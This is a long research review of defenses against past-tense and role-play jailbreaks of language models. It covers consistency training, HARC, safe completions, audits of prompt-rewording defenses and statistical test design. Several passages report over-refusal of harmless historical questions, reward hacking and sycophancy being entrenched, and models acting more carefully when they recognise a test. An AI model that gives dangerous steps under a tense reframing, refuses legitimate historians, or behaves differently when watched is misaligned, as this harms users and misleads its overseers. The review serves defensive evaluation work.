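The examples in output-based training stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads models to memorize the wording of the examples. In their on-policy version, the model writes a new answer to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, then scores that answer as if it were a reply to the plain prompt. For each token, the score is

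δ = log(probability from the model, given the altered prompt) − log(probability from the teacher, given the plain prompt).

Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 50%. The teacher, which sees the plain harmful request, gives that word only 1%. Then δ = ln(0.50/0.01) ≈ 3.9, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the two probabilities were equal, δ would be zero and nothing would change. The sum of δ over the words in an answer, averaged over the model's own answers, measures how far the model is from the teacher.

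Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and then attacked the results with a language model that they had trained separately against each one. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it hadn't practiced on. These are its success rates:

| Model | No consistency training | Output-based | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
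| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Han and colleagues contradict themselves about the output-based results. They write in the abstract that this training held off 87% of attacks on average, but in the introduction that the attacker broke 87%. The detailed figures above average 9.6% broken, or about 90% held off, so the introduction has the direction backwards. The results section gives a different average, 5% broken.

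The 0% for output-based training on gpt-oss-20b is also less impressive than it looks, because the training left the model hardly able to help anyone, including attackers. Afterwards it scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would get about 25%, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%.

After on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b kept most of its abilities, scoring 57.6% on the science test (down from 62.6%) and 88.4% in mathematics. Qwen3-8B lost much more, dropping from 57.1% to 37.9% in science and from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

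All the attacks used role-play and invented scenarios rather than changes in tense. The researchers measured over-refusal in detail for a separate task about safety warnings, but those results are little evidence of whether the jailbreak-trained models would refuse questions about history.

### Why is tense harder than an added role-play?

When someone puts a harmful request inside a role-play, the plain request is often still in the prompt, and a model can learn to find it and ignore the rest. A question like "How did knitters turn heels in 1900?" contains no separate present-tense request, because the time reference is part of the question.

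This is a particular problem for activation-based training, which needs tokens that both prompts share. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching activations at every position, but the models' behavior diverged, so they used only the longest shared ending. "How do I turn a heel?" and "How did knitters turn a heel?" both end in "turn a heel?", which may be enough to train on. "Write a guide to turning a heel" and "How did knitters turn heels in 1900?" have no shared ending except the marker that closes the prompt.

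*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) matches shared text by character position, which may pick up more words. A perfect match still wouldn't be desirable, because the model has to know that a question is about 1900 to answer it properly. Irpan and colleagues also warn that consistency training may teach models to ignore too much.

Output-based and on-policy training don't have this problem, because they compare answers rather than prompts. In one example, Han and colleagues rewrite the plain request as a question about a character in a novel that shares almost no words with it, even though they describe the jailbreak as containing the plain request. Pairs of requests in different tenses should therefore work just as well, at least technically.

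Choosing which response the model should copy is harder. If the plain request is "What are the steps for doing X?", the original model refuses, and training would teach it to refuse every past-tense version too. That is right for "What steps did people follow to do X?" but wrong for "How did people do X?" if most people who ask it want the story. Under the rule in the previous section, the model should answer the second question by telling the story without the steps.

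A developer could adapt the training setup from Han and colleagues' task about safety warnings, in which the teacher received a user's question, a relevant safety fact and an instruction not to refuse. The model being trained received only the question, and learned to mention the danger without being told. For this use, the teacher would receive a past-tense question and the written rule, so that the trained model learns to describe what happened without explaining the method. The approach depends on the teacher applying the rule well, since the trained model can't learn better answers than the teacher gives it.

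Another option is to match only the outcome. Gautam and colleagues mention a reinforcement learning method that doesn't need exact pairs of prompts. In principle, such a method could reward a model for giving operational detail equally often in each tense, while leaving it free to write about the past in the past tense. The two groups of questions would have to ask for equally dangerous help, or the training would equalize rates that should differ.

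### When consistency makes a model worse

A model that copies its own behavior also copies its faults. Africa and Mani (2026) studied this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately gave open-weight models one of four faults, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and measured how often the fault appeared before and after.

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues had tested. Each combination had 20 runs.

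| Fault | Activation-based | Output-based |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to score well on a task (reward hacking) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehavior after training on narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on irrelevant words in a restaurant review | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Activation-based and output-based training both greatly reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy on average. The increase is well established only for activation-based training, where sycophancy fell in 10% of runs. With output-based training, sycophancy fell in 35% of runs, so chance could explain the average increase.

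This seems to conflict with Irpan and colleagues, who found that both methods reduce sycophancy. But Irpan and colleagues' models mostly gave good answers to plain prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic when training began, so they often copied sycophantic responses. In a related comparison with five other methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models and hardly changed in versions already trained to be assistants. The risk may therefore be smaller for ordinary chatbots.

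The same thing could happen with time references. In Said and Sani's audit, the models gave unsafe answers to 60% of direct requests. Training them to treat the past like the present would lower the past-tense rate only towards 60%. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only pairs where the model refused the plain request. Their filter doesn't remove wrongful refusals, though. If a model wrongly refuses a present-tense question about a massacre, consistency training would teach it to refuse a historian's past-tense version as well.

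Africa and Mani also found that scores for harmful compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs. The average increased from 0.003 to 0.113 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale, which is still low. The extra fine-tuning may have contributed to the increase as much as the consistency did. They recommend testing a model for jailbreaks after consistency training as well as before.

Gautam and colleagues also studied Gemma models' tendency to produce text that resembles frustration after repeated rejections from a user. Output-based training almost eliminated this fault, but all three methods that work on internal states made it worse. The conference abstract of *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* concludes that the part of the model being matched has to suit the fault. This is one more reason to compare answers rather than internal states when training models to handle tense.

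In their experiments, output-based training on jailbreaks alone also reduced sycophancy, so training on one kind of framing can help with a different one. It is still unknown whether this training would also help with tense.

### Training models to judge the answer

In safe-completion training, OpenAI rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, rather than for choosing correctly between answering and refusing. Suppose the reward is simply helpfulness times safety, each from 0 to 1. For "How did people do X?", the options might score:

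| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full method | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An account without the method | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

This method serves historians better than any method that only teaches refusals. It should also be less sensitive to tense, because its reward depends on the answer.

No published test isolates the effect of safe completions on the difference between tenses, but OpenAI had adopted them before it released GPT-5.1. In Said and Sani's audit, that model still gave more unsafe answers about the past than about the present. Some of these may have been partial answers of the kind OpenAI intended, which the audit's strict judge would still have marked unsafe. But the judge applied the same standard to both tenses, so safe completions evidently hadn't removed the difference.

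Deliberative alignment teaches a model its developer's safety policy and trains it to reason about how the policy applies before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 this way, but past-tense requests still often succeeded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the break between a model's reasoning and its answer works like a built-in output filter, since the model can still change its response at that point.

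Summaries of the o1 models' reasoning suggest that they identified the harm but allowed it as history. If so, the problem may have been more the policy they had learned than their reasoning. A policy that explicitly denies historical exceptions for dangerous methods, as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec does, gives a model less basis for allowing such requests. It could also make the model refuse more historians, unless the policy calls for a historical account instead of a refusal.

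Output classifiers are separate models that check an answer before the user sees it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest them as a solution, because recognizing a harmful answer seems easier than anticipating every wording of a request. They didn't test one as a defense.

The judges in tense studies do much the same job, so their error rates give a rough idea of what to expect. Said and Sani's judge caught about 87% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 13% of safe ones. Suppose a classifier with these error rates checked 1,000 answers about history, 10 of them unsafe. It would block

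0.87 × 10 ≈ 9 unsafe answers and 0.13 × 990 ≈ 129 safe ones.

More than nine in ten blocked answers would be harmless. The share would be lower for ordinary history, because the judge saw only answers to harmful requests, where safe and unsafe answers are harder to tell apart. Still, a classifier for historical material has to be very accurate on safe answers to avoid blocking many of them. It should also detect usable steps rather than grim subjects, or it will repeat the mistakes of the filter that cut sentences from Osman Agha's memoir.

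### Linking harmfulness to refusal

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues developed, trains a model to produce its internal signals for harmfulness and refusal together, so that a jailbreak can't easily weaken just one of them. For a harmful prompt, it reduces

max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_refusal),

where *p* is the strength of each signal and *m* is a minimum that both should reach. If *m* is 0.5 and a prompt has a harmfulness signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of only 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, training pushes both signals down to zero or below. HARC does the same for the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognizes the harm only once it has started writing. Further terms in the loss teach explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

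The researchers compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The average attack success covers four kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR and CodeAttack.

| Model and training | Average attack success | PAIR | CodeAttack | XSTest, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 47.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
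| Llama-3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 6.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 74.8% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 15.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 14.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, much as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. HARC reduced these refusals and stopped more attacks overall, the best combination among the methods here, although the studies used different models and tests. RepBend, a competing method, cut the average attack success rate on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model then refused every harmless request in XSTest, so a low attack success rate can be misleading on its own.

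None of the four attacks changed the tense of a request. HARC worked well against PAIR, the attack most similar to a tense change, but did little against CodeAttack, which left almost no signal to strengthen. HARC could fail in the same way if a model treats a past-tense question as harmless history.

The check on the answer might not help either, since a historical account may not describe the method within the first 32 tokens. The low refusal rate on XSTest is a good sign for historians, but a gruesome opening sentence might still activate both signals and end a legitimate answer. Chua and colleagues would need to test HARC on real historical questions to find out.

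HARC is also unsuitable for protecting open-weight models from people who modify them. The researchers found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undoes it.

### Does rewording the prompt help?

Some defenses leave the model unchanged and alter or inspect the prompt. One is SemanticSmooth, whose rewordings include putting verbs in the past tense.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited SemanticSmooth and five other defenses on six open-weight models. They used 100 jailbreak prompts that people had already published, many of them fluent requests with a role-play, a persona or a hypothetical scenario. They conclude that these prompts break the assumptions behind all six defenses:

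- SemanticSmooth assumes that rewording will break an attack without changing the meaning of the prompt. Here the meaning is the attack, so it survives.
- A defense that makes random changes to individual characters increased the success rate in some cases.
- Deleting text from the end of a prompt made no difference, however much the defense deleted.
- A filter for statistically unusual text flagged none of 3,000 cases.
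- A monitor that follows a whole conversation missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

Against attacks of the same kind, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense. This is a fair test of whether the defenses stop common jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure the effect of tense separately.

The argument about SemanticSmooth should apply to past-tense questions too. A paraphrase of "How did people do X?" is usually still a question about the past. A defense could instead rewrite every question in the present tense and check whether the model refuses that version. This would catch more disguised requests, but it would also turn a historian's question into a request for instructions. Neither approach can tell a historian from someone who would misuse the answer, because both act before the model has written an answer to check.

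### A training set for every time frame

The main flaw in the 2024 training data was that past-tense questions about dangerous subjects always led to refusals. A better set would include harmful and acceptable questions in every time frame. For a dangerous activity X with a method that still works, it could contain these requests:

| Time frame | Wants the method | Could want the method or the story | Wants causes or effects |
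|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "What are the steps for doing X?" | "How do people do X?" | "Why is X common?" |
| Past | "What steps did people follow to do X?" | "How did people do X?" | "Why did X become common?" |
| Future | "What steps will people follow to do X next year?" | "How will people do X next year?" | "Will X become more common?" |
| Hypothetical | "If someone wanted to do X, what steps would they follow?" | "How might someone do X?" | "What would happen if X became common?" |
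| Answer to train on | Decline to give the steps | A general account without the steps | A full answer |

With 50 dangerous activities, this gives 600 examples. Exactly a third of the examples in each time frame decline to give the steps, so the tense alone says nothing about whether to decline:

P(decline | past) = P(decline | present) = 1/3.

In the 2024 set, the corresponding share for past-tense questions about dangerous subjects was 100%.

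The set should also vary the other features that tend to change with tense. Each cell needs commands and questions, with and without dates, some about "I" and some about other people. Otherwise the model might learn to refuse commands and answer questions, which is one of the weaknesses it started with.

Some training examples should break the pattern for good reasons. The model should give the steps for obsolete methods or harmless activities whatever the tense of the question, and it should immediately give safety advice to people who describe an emergency.

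Acceptable questions with alarming words are especially important. To produce them, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, hide one word of a harmful request at a time and measure how much this changes the probability of a refusal. Another language model then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words, and the researchers train their model on helpful answers to those requests. Together with a technique that makes refusals depend less on the formatting around a prompt, this reduced over-refusal by more than 58%. They didn't test tense, but hiding a date or the word "did" could show how much a time reference affects a refusal.

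Liu and colleagues also noticed that over-refusal kept rising during reinforcement learning after the reward was already close to its maximum. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed this increase. Training should therefore include harmless historical questions and penalize the model for refusing them.

The 600 examples would also need to be mixed with many ordinary conversations, since the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment went wrong when there were too few. The middle column would probably be the most expensive to write, because someone has to decide how much detail an account can include before it becomes a method. Historians and experts in the dangerous subject could write those answers together.

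## How can a test separate framing from substance?

A model trained on requests in every time frame could still learn the wrong lesson, such as refusing everything about dangerous subjects. Comparing past and present versions of harmful requests wouldn't reveal this, because the model would treat both alike. A better test also varies the help requested while keeping the time reference the same.

### A crossed design

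In a crossed design, every time reference appears with every kind of request. For one topic, this gives eight prompts:

| Time reference | Seeks the method | Seeks only the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "What steps do knitters follow to turn a heel?" | "What reasons do knitters have to turn a heel?" |
| Past | "What steps did knitters follow to turn a heel?" | "What reasons did knitters have to turn a heel?" |
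| Future | "What steps will knitters follow to turn a heel?" | "What reasons will knitters have to turn a heel?" |
| Hypothetical | "What steps would knitters follow to turn a heel?" | "What reasons would knitters have to turn a heel?" |

Only one word changes within a column, and two within a row. All eight prompts are nine-word questions about knitters, without a date.

A real test would use dangerous activities whose methods still work. The model should withhold the steps in the left column and answer everything in the right one. The test also needs harmless activities like knitting, for which the model should answer all eight questions. Otherwise a model could score well by refusing any request that contains the word "steps".

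Klerings and colleagues separated mood from tense by using questions for all three tenses, and other features need the same treatment. The basic prompts hold them constant, and extra prompts change them one at a time:

| Feature | Basic prompts | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical mood | Question | "List the steps knitters followed to turn a heel." |
| Named date | None | "Last year", "this year" or "next year" |
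| Length | Nine words | The same question after a neutral sentence about knitting |
| Person | "Knitters" | "I" |

Some combinations don't make sense. "What steps did I follow?" is a strange question for a chatbot, and a hypothetical question has no natural date. Crossing all four features with the basic prompts would take 8 × 2⁴ = 128 prompts per topic, while changing one feature at a time takes at most 40.

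Using several wordings also protects against a result that depends on a single phrase. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, repeated a two-by-two design in three wordings chosen in advance.

Models sometimes respond differently even when nothing important has changed. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, recommends placebo changes, which shouldn't affect the correct response. Replacing "knitters" with "people who knit" would be an example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, that would mean sending the same prompts twice.

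Suppose that 8% of responses change when the same prompt is run again, 12% change after a placebo, and 20% change with the tense. Only about 8 percentage points (20 minus 12) are due to the tense. With several placebos, Reynolds advises subtracting the average change rather than the largest, because the largest of several noisy figures tends to be too high.

### Are the pairs really matched?

Two prompts can look alike but be requests for different help. For example, "What steps will knitters follow?" can be read as a request for a forecast. The prompt writer knows the test's purpose and may overlook such differences, so other people should check the pairs.

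A reasonable check would work like this:

1. Recruit raters who don't know that the test concerns time. For dangerous subjects, they should know enough to tell whether an old method still works.
2. Show them pairs in random order. Some pairs differ in time, some in substance, and some only in a placebo change, so that the raters can't easily guess the hypothesis.
3. Ask whether a full, correct answer to each prompt would let a reader do the same things.
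4. Keep a time pair only if all three raters say yes, and a substance pair only if all three say no.

Researchers should choose the correct responses and the rule for dropping pairs before they see any model's answers. Reynolds tested three models on a prompt that referred to "the previous instruction" after two conflicting instructions. The expected response was to point out the ambiguity, but two models followed one instruction and the third followed the other. Reynolds kept the original scoring and marked the item for review by people who hadn't seen the answers, because changing the scoring then would have meant basing the correct response on what the models did.

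Answers to matched questions can still differ in substance, so judges should rate how useful each answer is as well as whether the model refused. Tests should also leave room for a full answer. Klerings and colleagues stopped every answer at 300 tokens, roughly 200 words. A direct answer may start with the steps, while a historical one may use all 300 tokens on background, which would make the past tense look safer than it is.

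The judge needs its own matched test. Someone can rewrite 50 answers in another tense without changing the steps. If the judge rates the two versions differently, part of any difference between tenses comes from the judge.

### The time effect and the substance effect

Count a prompt as answered if the response gives the help it seeks, which means usable steps for questions about the method and a real explanation for questions about causes. Two measures then summarize the results:

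time effect = % answered in the past − % answered in the present, for the same help

substance effect = % answered about causes − % answered about the method, for the same time reference

The same formula for the time effect works for future and hypothetical prompts. It should be close to zero, while the substance effect should be close to 100 points for dangerous activities. These are the results for four extreme models:

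| Model | Method, present | Method, past | Causes, present | Causes, past | Time effect | Substance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Goes by tense | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Goes by substance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

A model that refuses every request has a perfect time effect of zero, and so does a model that gives dangerous instructions to everyone. Both also have a substance effect of zero, because neither distinguishes a request for the method from a request for the causes.

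A test should also report the time effect separately for questions about method and questions about causes. A positive effect on method questions means that models give dangerous steps when the request is in the past tense, while a negative effect on cause questions means that models refuse historians more often than people who ask about the present.

Klerings and colleagues' results for the small model Gemma-2 2B allow a rough version of this calculation, though their acceptable requests were about related harmless subjects rather than the causes of the same activity. The substance effect was 84 − 11 = 73 points for present-tense questions, 83 − 17 = 66 for past-tense questions and 92 − 24 = 68 for conditional ones, so the model distinguished most harmful requests from acceptable ones in every form. The past tense had a time effect of +6 points on harmful requests and −1 on acceptable ones.

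### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose that a researcher sends a model 200 matched pairs of requests for dangerous methods, one version in the present tense and one in the past. The results (which are invented) are:

| | Answered in the present | Not answered in the present |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the past | 20 | 30 |
| Not answered in the past | 10 | 140 |

The model answered 50 past-tense requests (25%) and 30 present-tense ones (15%), so the time effect is 10 points. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, helps determine whether chance could explain this. It uses only the pairs in which the response changed:

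(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10.

The other 160 pairs got the same response in both tenses, so they don't indicate which tense gets more answers. If tense made no difference, each of the 40 changed pairs would be equally likely to favor the past or the present. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would then happen about 0.2% of the time, which is the p-value of 0.002. This is not the probability that tense has no effect, which would also depend on how plausible an effect was beforehand.

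The result depends heavily on how the changed pairs split. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) includes an example that also has 40 changed pairs, but they split 25 to 15. The statistic is only 2.5 and p is about 0.11, which is weak evidence of a difference.

The formula is an approximation that works badly when few pairs have changed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) calculates the coin-flip probability exactly when fewer than 25 pairs have changed, and otherwise uses a slightly more cautious formula that subtracts one from the difference before squaring. In this example, the cautious formula gives 19² / 40 ≈ 9.0 and a p-value of about 0.003.

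Treating the two sets of prompts as unrelated would waste information. An unpaired comparison of 25% with 15% gives a p-value of about 0.012, because it does not account for some requests being easy in both tenses and others being hard in both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two versions of a request.

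A p-value doesn't show how large the effect is. The 95% margin of error here is about 6 points, so the data are consistent with a time effect of 4 to 16 points.

The test is also less informative for models that rarely fail. If only five pairs change, the p-value is above 0.06 even when all five changes favor the past version. With no changes in 200 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1.5%, which is too high for the gravest harms.

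### Why do both versions need the same number of attempts?

Twenty attempts with a 5% chance each succeed at least once for about 64% of requests. If a researcher sent each past-tense request twenty times and each present-tense request once, about 122 of 200 pairs would succeed only in the past and 4 only in the present, even if tense made no difference. McNemar's statistic would be

(122 − 4)² / (122 + 4) ≈ 110.

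The researcher would have overwhelming evidence for an effect that doesn't exist.

Each version of a request also needs the same number of wordings. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion generated a new past-tense question for each of twenty attempts. A fair comparison would use twenty different present-tense wordings rather than repeat one, because a new wording may succeed where the old one kept failing.

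Reporting the average success per attempt alongside the best of several is often better, because the average doesn't grow with the number of attempts. More attempts make the average more precise, but only up to a point. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, collecting six answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by 5/9. Even unlimited answers would reduce it by only 2/3, and reducing it further requires more questions. So once each prompt has a few answers, adding topics usually helps more than adding attempts.

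Miller also advises against making a model's output less random just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behavior under test and can even increase the variance between questions.

### When 200 pairs are really 50

The researcher might get 200 pairs by wording each of 50 topics four ways. If a model answers a past-tense question about one fraud, it may well answer the other three wordings too, so the four pairs aren't independent evidence.

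If *r* is the correlation between pairs from the same topic, and each topic has *m* pairs, one can correct McNemar's statistic roughly by dividing it by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

With four pairs per topic, the example gives:

| Correlation within a topic | Corrected statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 1 = 10 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 2.5 = 4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | 0.11 |

The same 30 to 10 split could therefore be strong or weak evidence. Miller found a similar problem in a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62.

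A more reliable method is to resample whole topics. The researcher draws 50 topics at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the time effect from all their prompts. After thousands of such draws, the spread of the results shows how much the effect depends on the choice of topics. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that can resample whole groups this way.

Klerings and colleagues resampled their prompts 10,000 times. Each time, they selected the most successful grammatical form again instead of keeping the one that was most successful in the full data. This accounts for the role of luck in producing the highest of several rates.

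Four time references also allow six pairwise comparisons. Multiplying each p-value by six is a simple precaution and would raise 0.002 to about 0.01.

### How do existing tests compare?

**Contrast sets** are the closest model for the half of the design that tests substance. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that experts make small edits to test questions so that the correct answer changes. One example changes "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited questions than on the originals.

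A test of temporal framing needs both contrast sets and time pairs. In a time pair, the wording changes but the correct response stays the same. Gardner and colleagues describe this as typical of adversarial examples, which they call almost the opposite of contrast sets.

Gardner and colleagues also count a model as consistent only if it gets every version in a set right. In the crossed design, a model that refuses everything would respond correctly to four of the eight prompts about each dangerous activity, so it wouldn't count as consistent on any of them. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without checking which ones a model gets wrong, because checking would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses. A contrast set can show that a model's judgment is wrong, but even a perfect score can't show that it is right, because nobody can test every possible edit.

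Reynolds's benchmark has 18 prompts in nine pairs, mostly about whether a model should follow an instruction or treat it as quoted text. For eight pairs, a model gets credit only if both responses are right. Together, three small models fully succeeded on 36 of 54 prompts (67%) but only 12 of 24 pairs (50%).

One pair contrasts an urgent instruction to print a color word with a hypothetical question about such an instruction. The model has to print the word in the first case and classify a sentence in the second, so the pair changes the task along with the framing. Reynolds acknowledges that all nine pairs have this problem. The benchmark is a useful example of how to score pairs, but it doesn't include matched time references.

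**Automated tense probes** are the easiest to run. Garak's are only in English and include no matched direct requests or harmless questions about history. Instead of searching for refusal phrases, garak can use a detector trained on about 19,900 artificial examples. This detector may recognize refusals better, but it still doesn't measure whether an answer is useful.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists 46 passes in 256 responses for Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B on the past-tense probe and, in a separate entry, 103 passes in 256 on the future-tense probe. Without results for direct requests, these figures don't show how much either tense changed the model's responses.

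Microsoft's *Converters* lists a tool in the company's PyRIT testing software that changes the tense of a prompt. The tool could help draft the time pairs, but people would still have to check them and write the questions about causes.

### Judge errors

A judge's mistakes can make a response seem to change. If a judge mislabels 5% of answers at random, about 19 of 200 pairs will seem to change even if none did:

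200 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 19.

These false changes should favor each tense about equally, so they mostly make a real effect harder to detect. Errors that are more common in one tense can bias the comparison, so people should check a sample of answers from every time reference and both kinds of help, and report the judge's errors separately for each.

A judge model can agree with human labels often and still miss partial successes. In Reynolds's benchmark, 11 of the 54 responses were partial successes. The judge model that agreed with the human labels most often on task success recognized none of them, and it got its high score partly by labeling almost everything a full success or a failure. In a test of temporal framing, such a judge could miss historical accounts that include half of the steps. The sample that humans label should include plenty of partial answers, even if they are rare.

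### Languages without a past tense

Changing "do" to "did" moves an English question into the past. Mandarin verbs have no tense, so speakers often indicate the past with words such as "before" or "last year", or leave it to context. A Mandarin test therefore can't always change the time without also changing the time words. It can compare several ways of indicating the past, but if its results differ from the English ones, the added words might be the cause.

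Translating the English prompts literally would keep the design consistent but could produce questions nobody would ask. *AfriSyCo* used questions in African languages, but the follow-up messages that varied the pressure were in English. The researchers note that this gave them tighter control but didn't show that the messages would work the same way in the native languages. For temporal framing, native speakers should write the prompts, as they did for HausaSafety, and separate raters should check the pairs again in each language.

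### Leaked questions and models that recognize a test

Public test questions can end up in training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their code and jailbreak results, and anyone can download garak. A model that has learned to refuse those past-tense questions may have a small time effect on the test but a large one on other questions. Reynolds cites research in which models did better on public tests than on new, independently written ones.

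The best precaution is to keep some topics private and compare the results with those on public topics. If the time effect is 2 points on public topics and 15 on private ones of similar difficulty, the model has probably learned the public questions. Klerings and colleagues withheld their full list of harmful prompts to prevent misuse, which also makes it harder for developers to train on them by accident. But other researchers then can't easily check whether the pairs match.

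A model may also recognize that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test before. A blunt request for the steps of a crime looks like a safety test, while a question about the past looks more like homework. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, it could refuse the blunt request for that reason and still answer the question about the past. The test would then show a time effect that might be smaller in ordinary use, where the model would be less careful with direct requests too.

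*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave models classic psychology experiments, sometimes naming the experiment and sometimes presenting the same task as routine. It also replaced the textbook material with invented material of the same structure. A test of temporal framing could similarly tell the model in half of the conversations that it is taking a safety test. If the time effect shrinks because the model becomes stricter about the past, ordinary users may get more dangerous answers than the test suggests. If it shrinks because the model refuses everything, that will also show up in its answers to the questions about causes.
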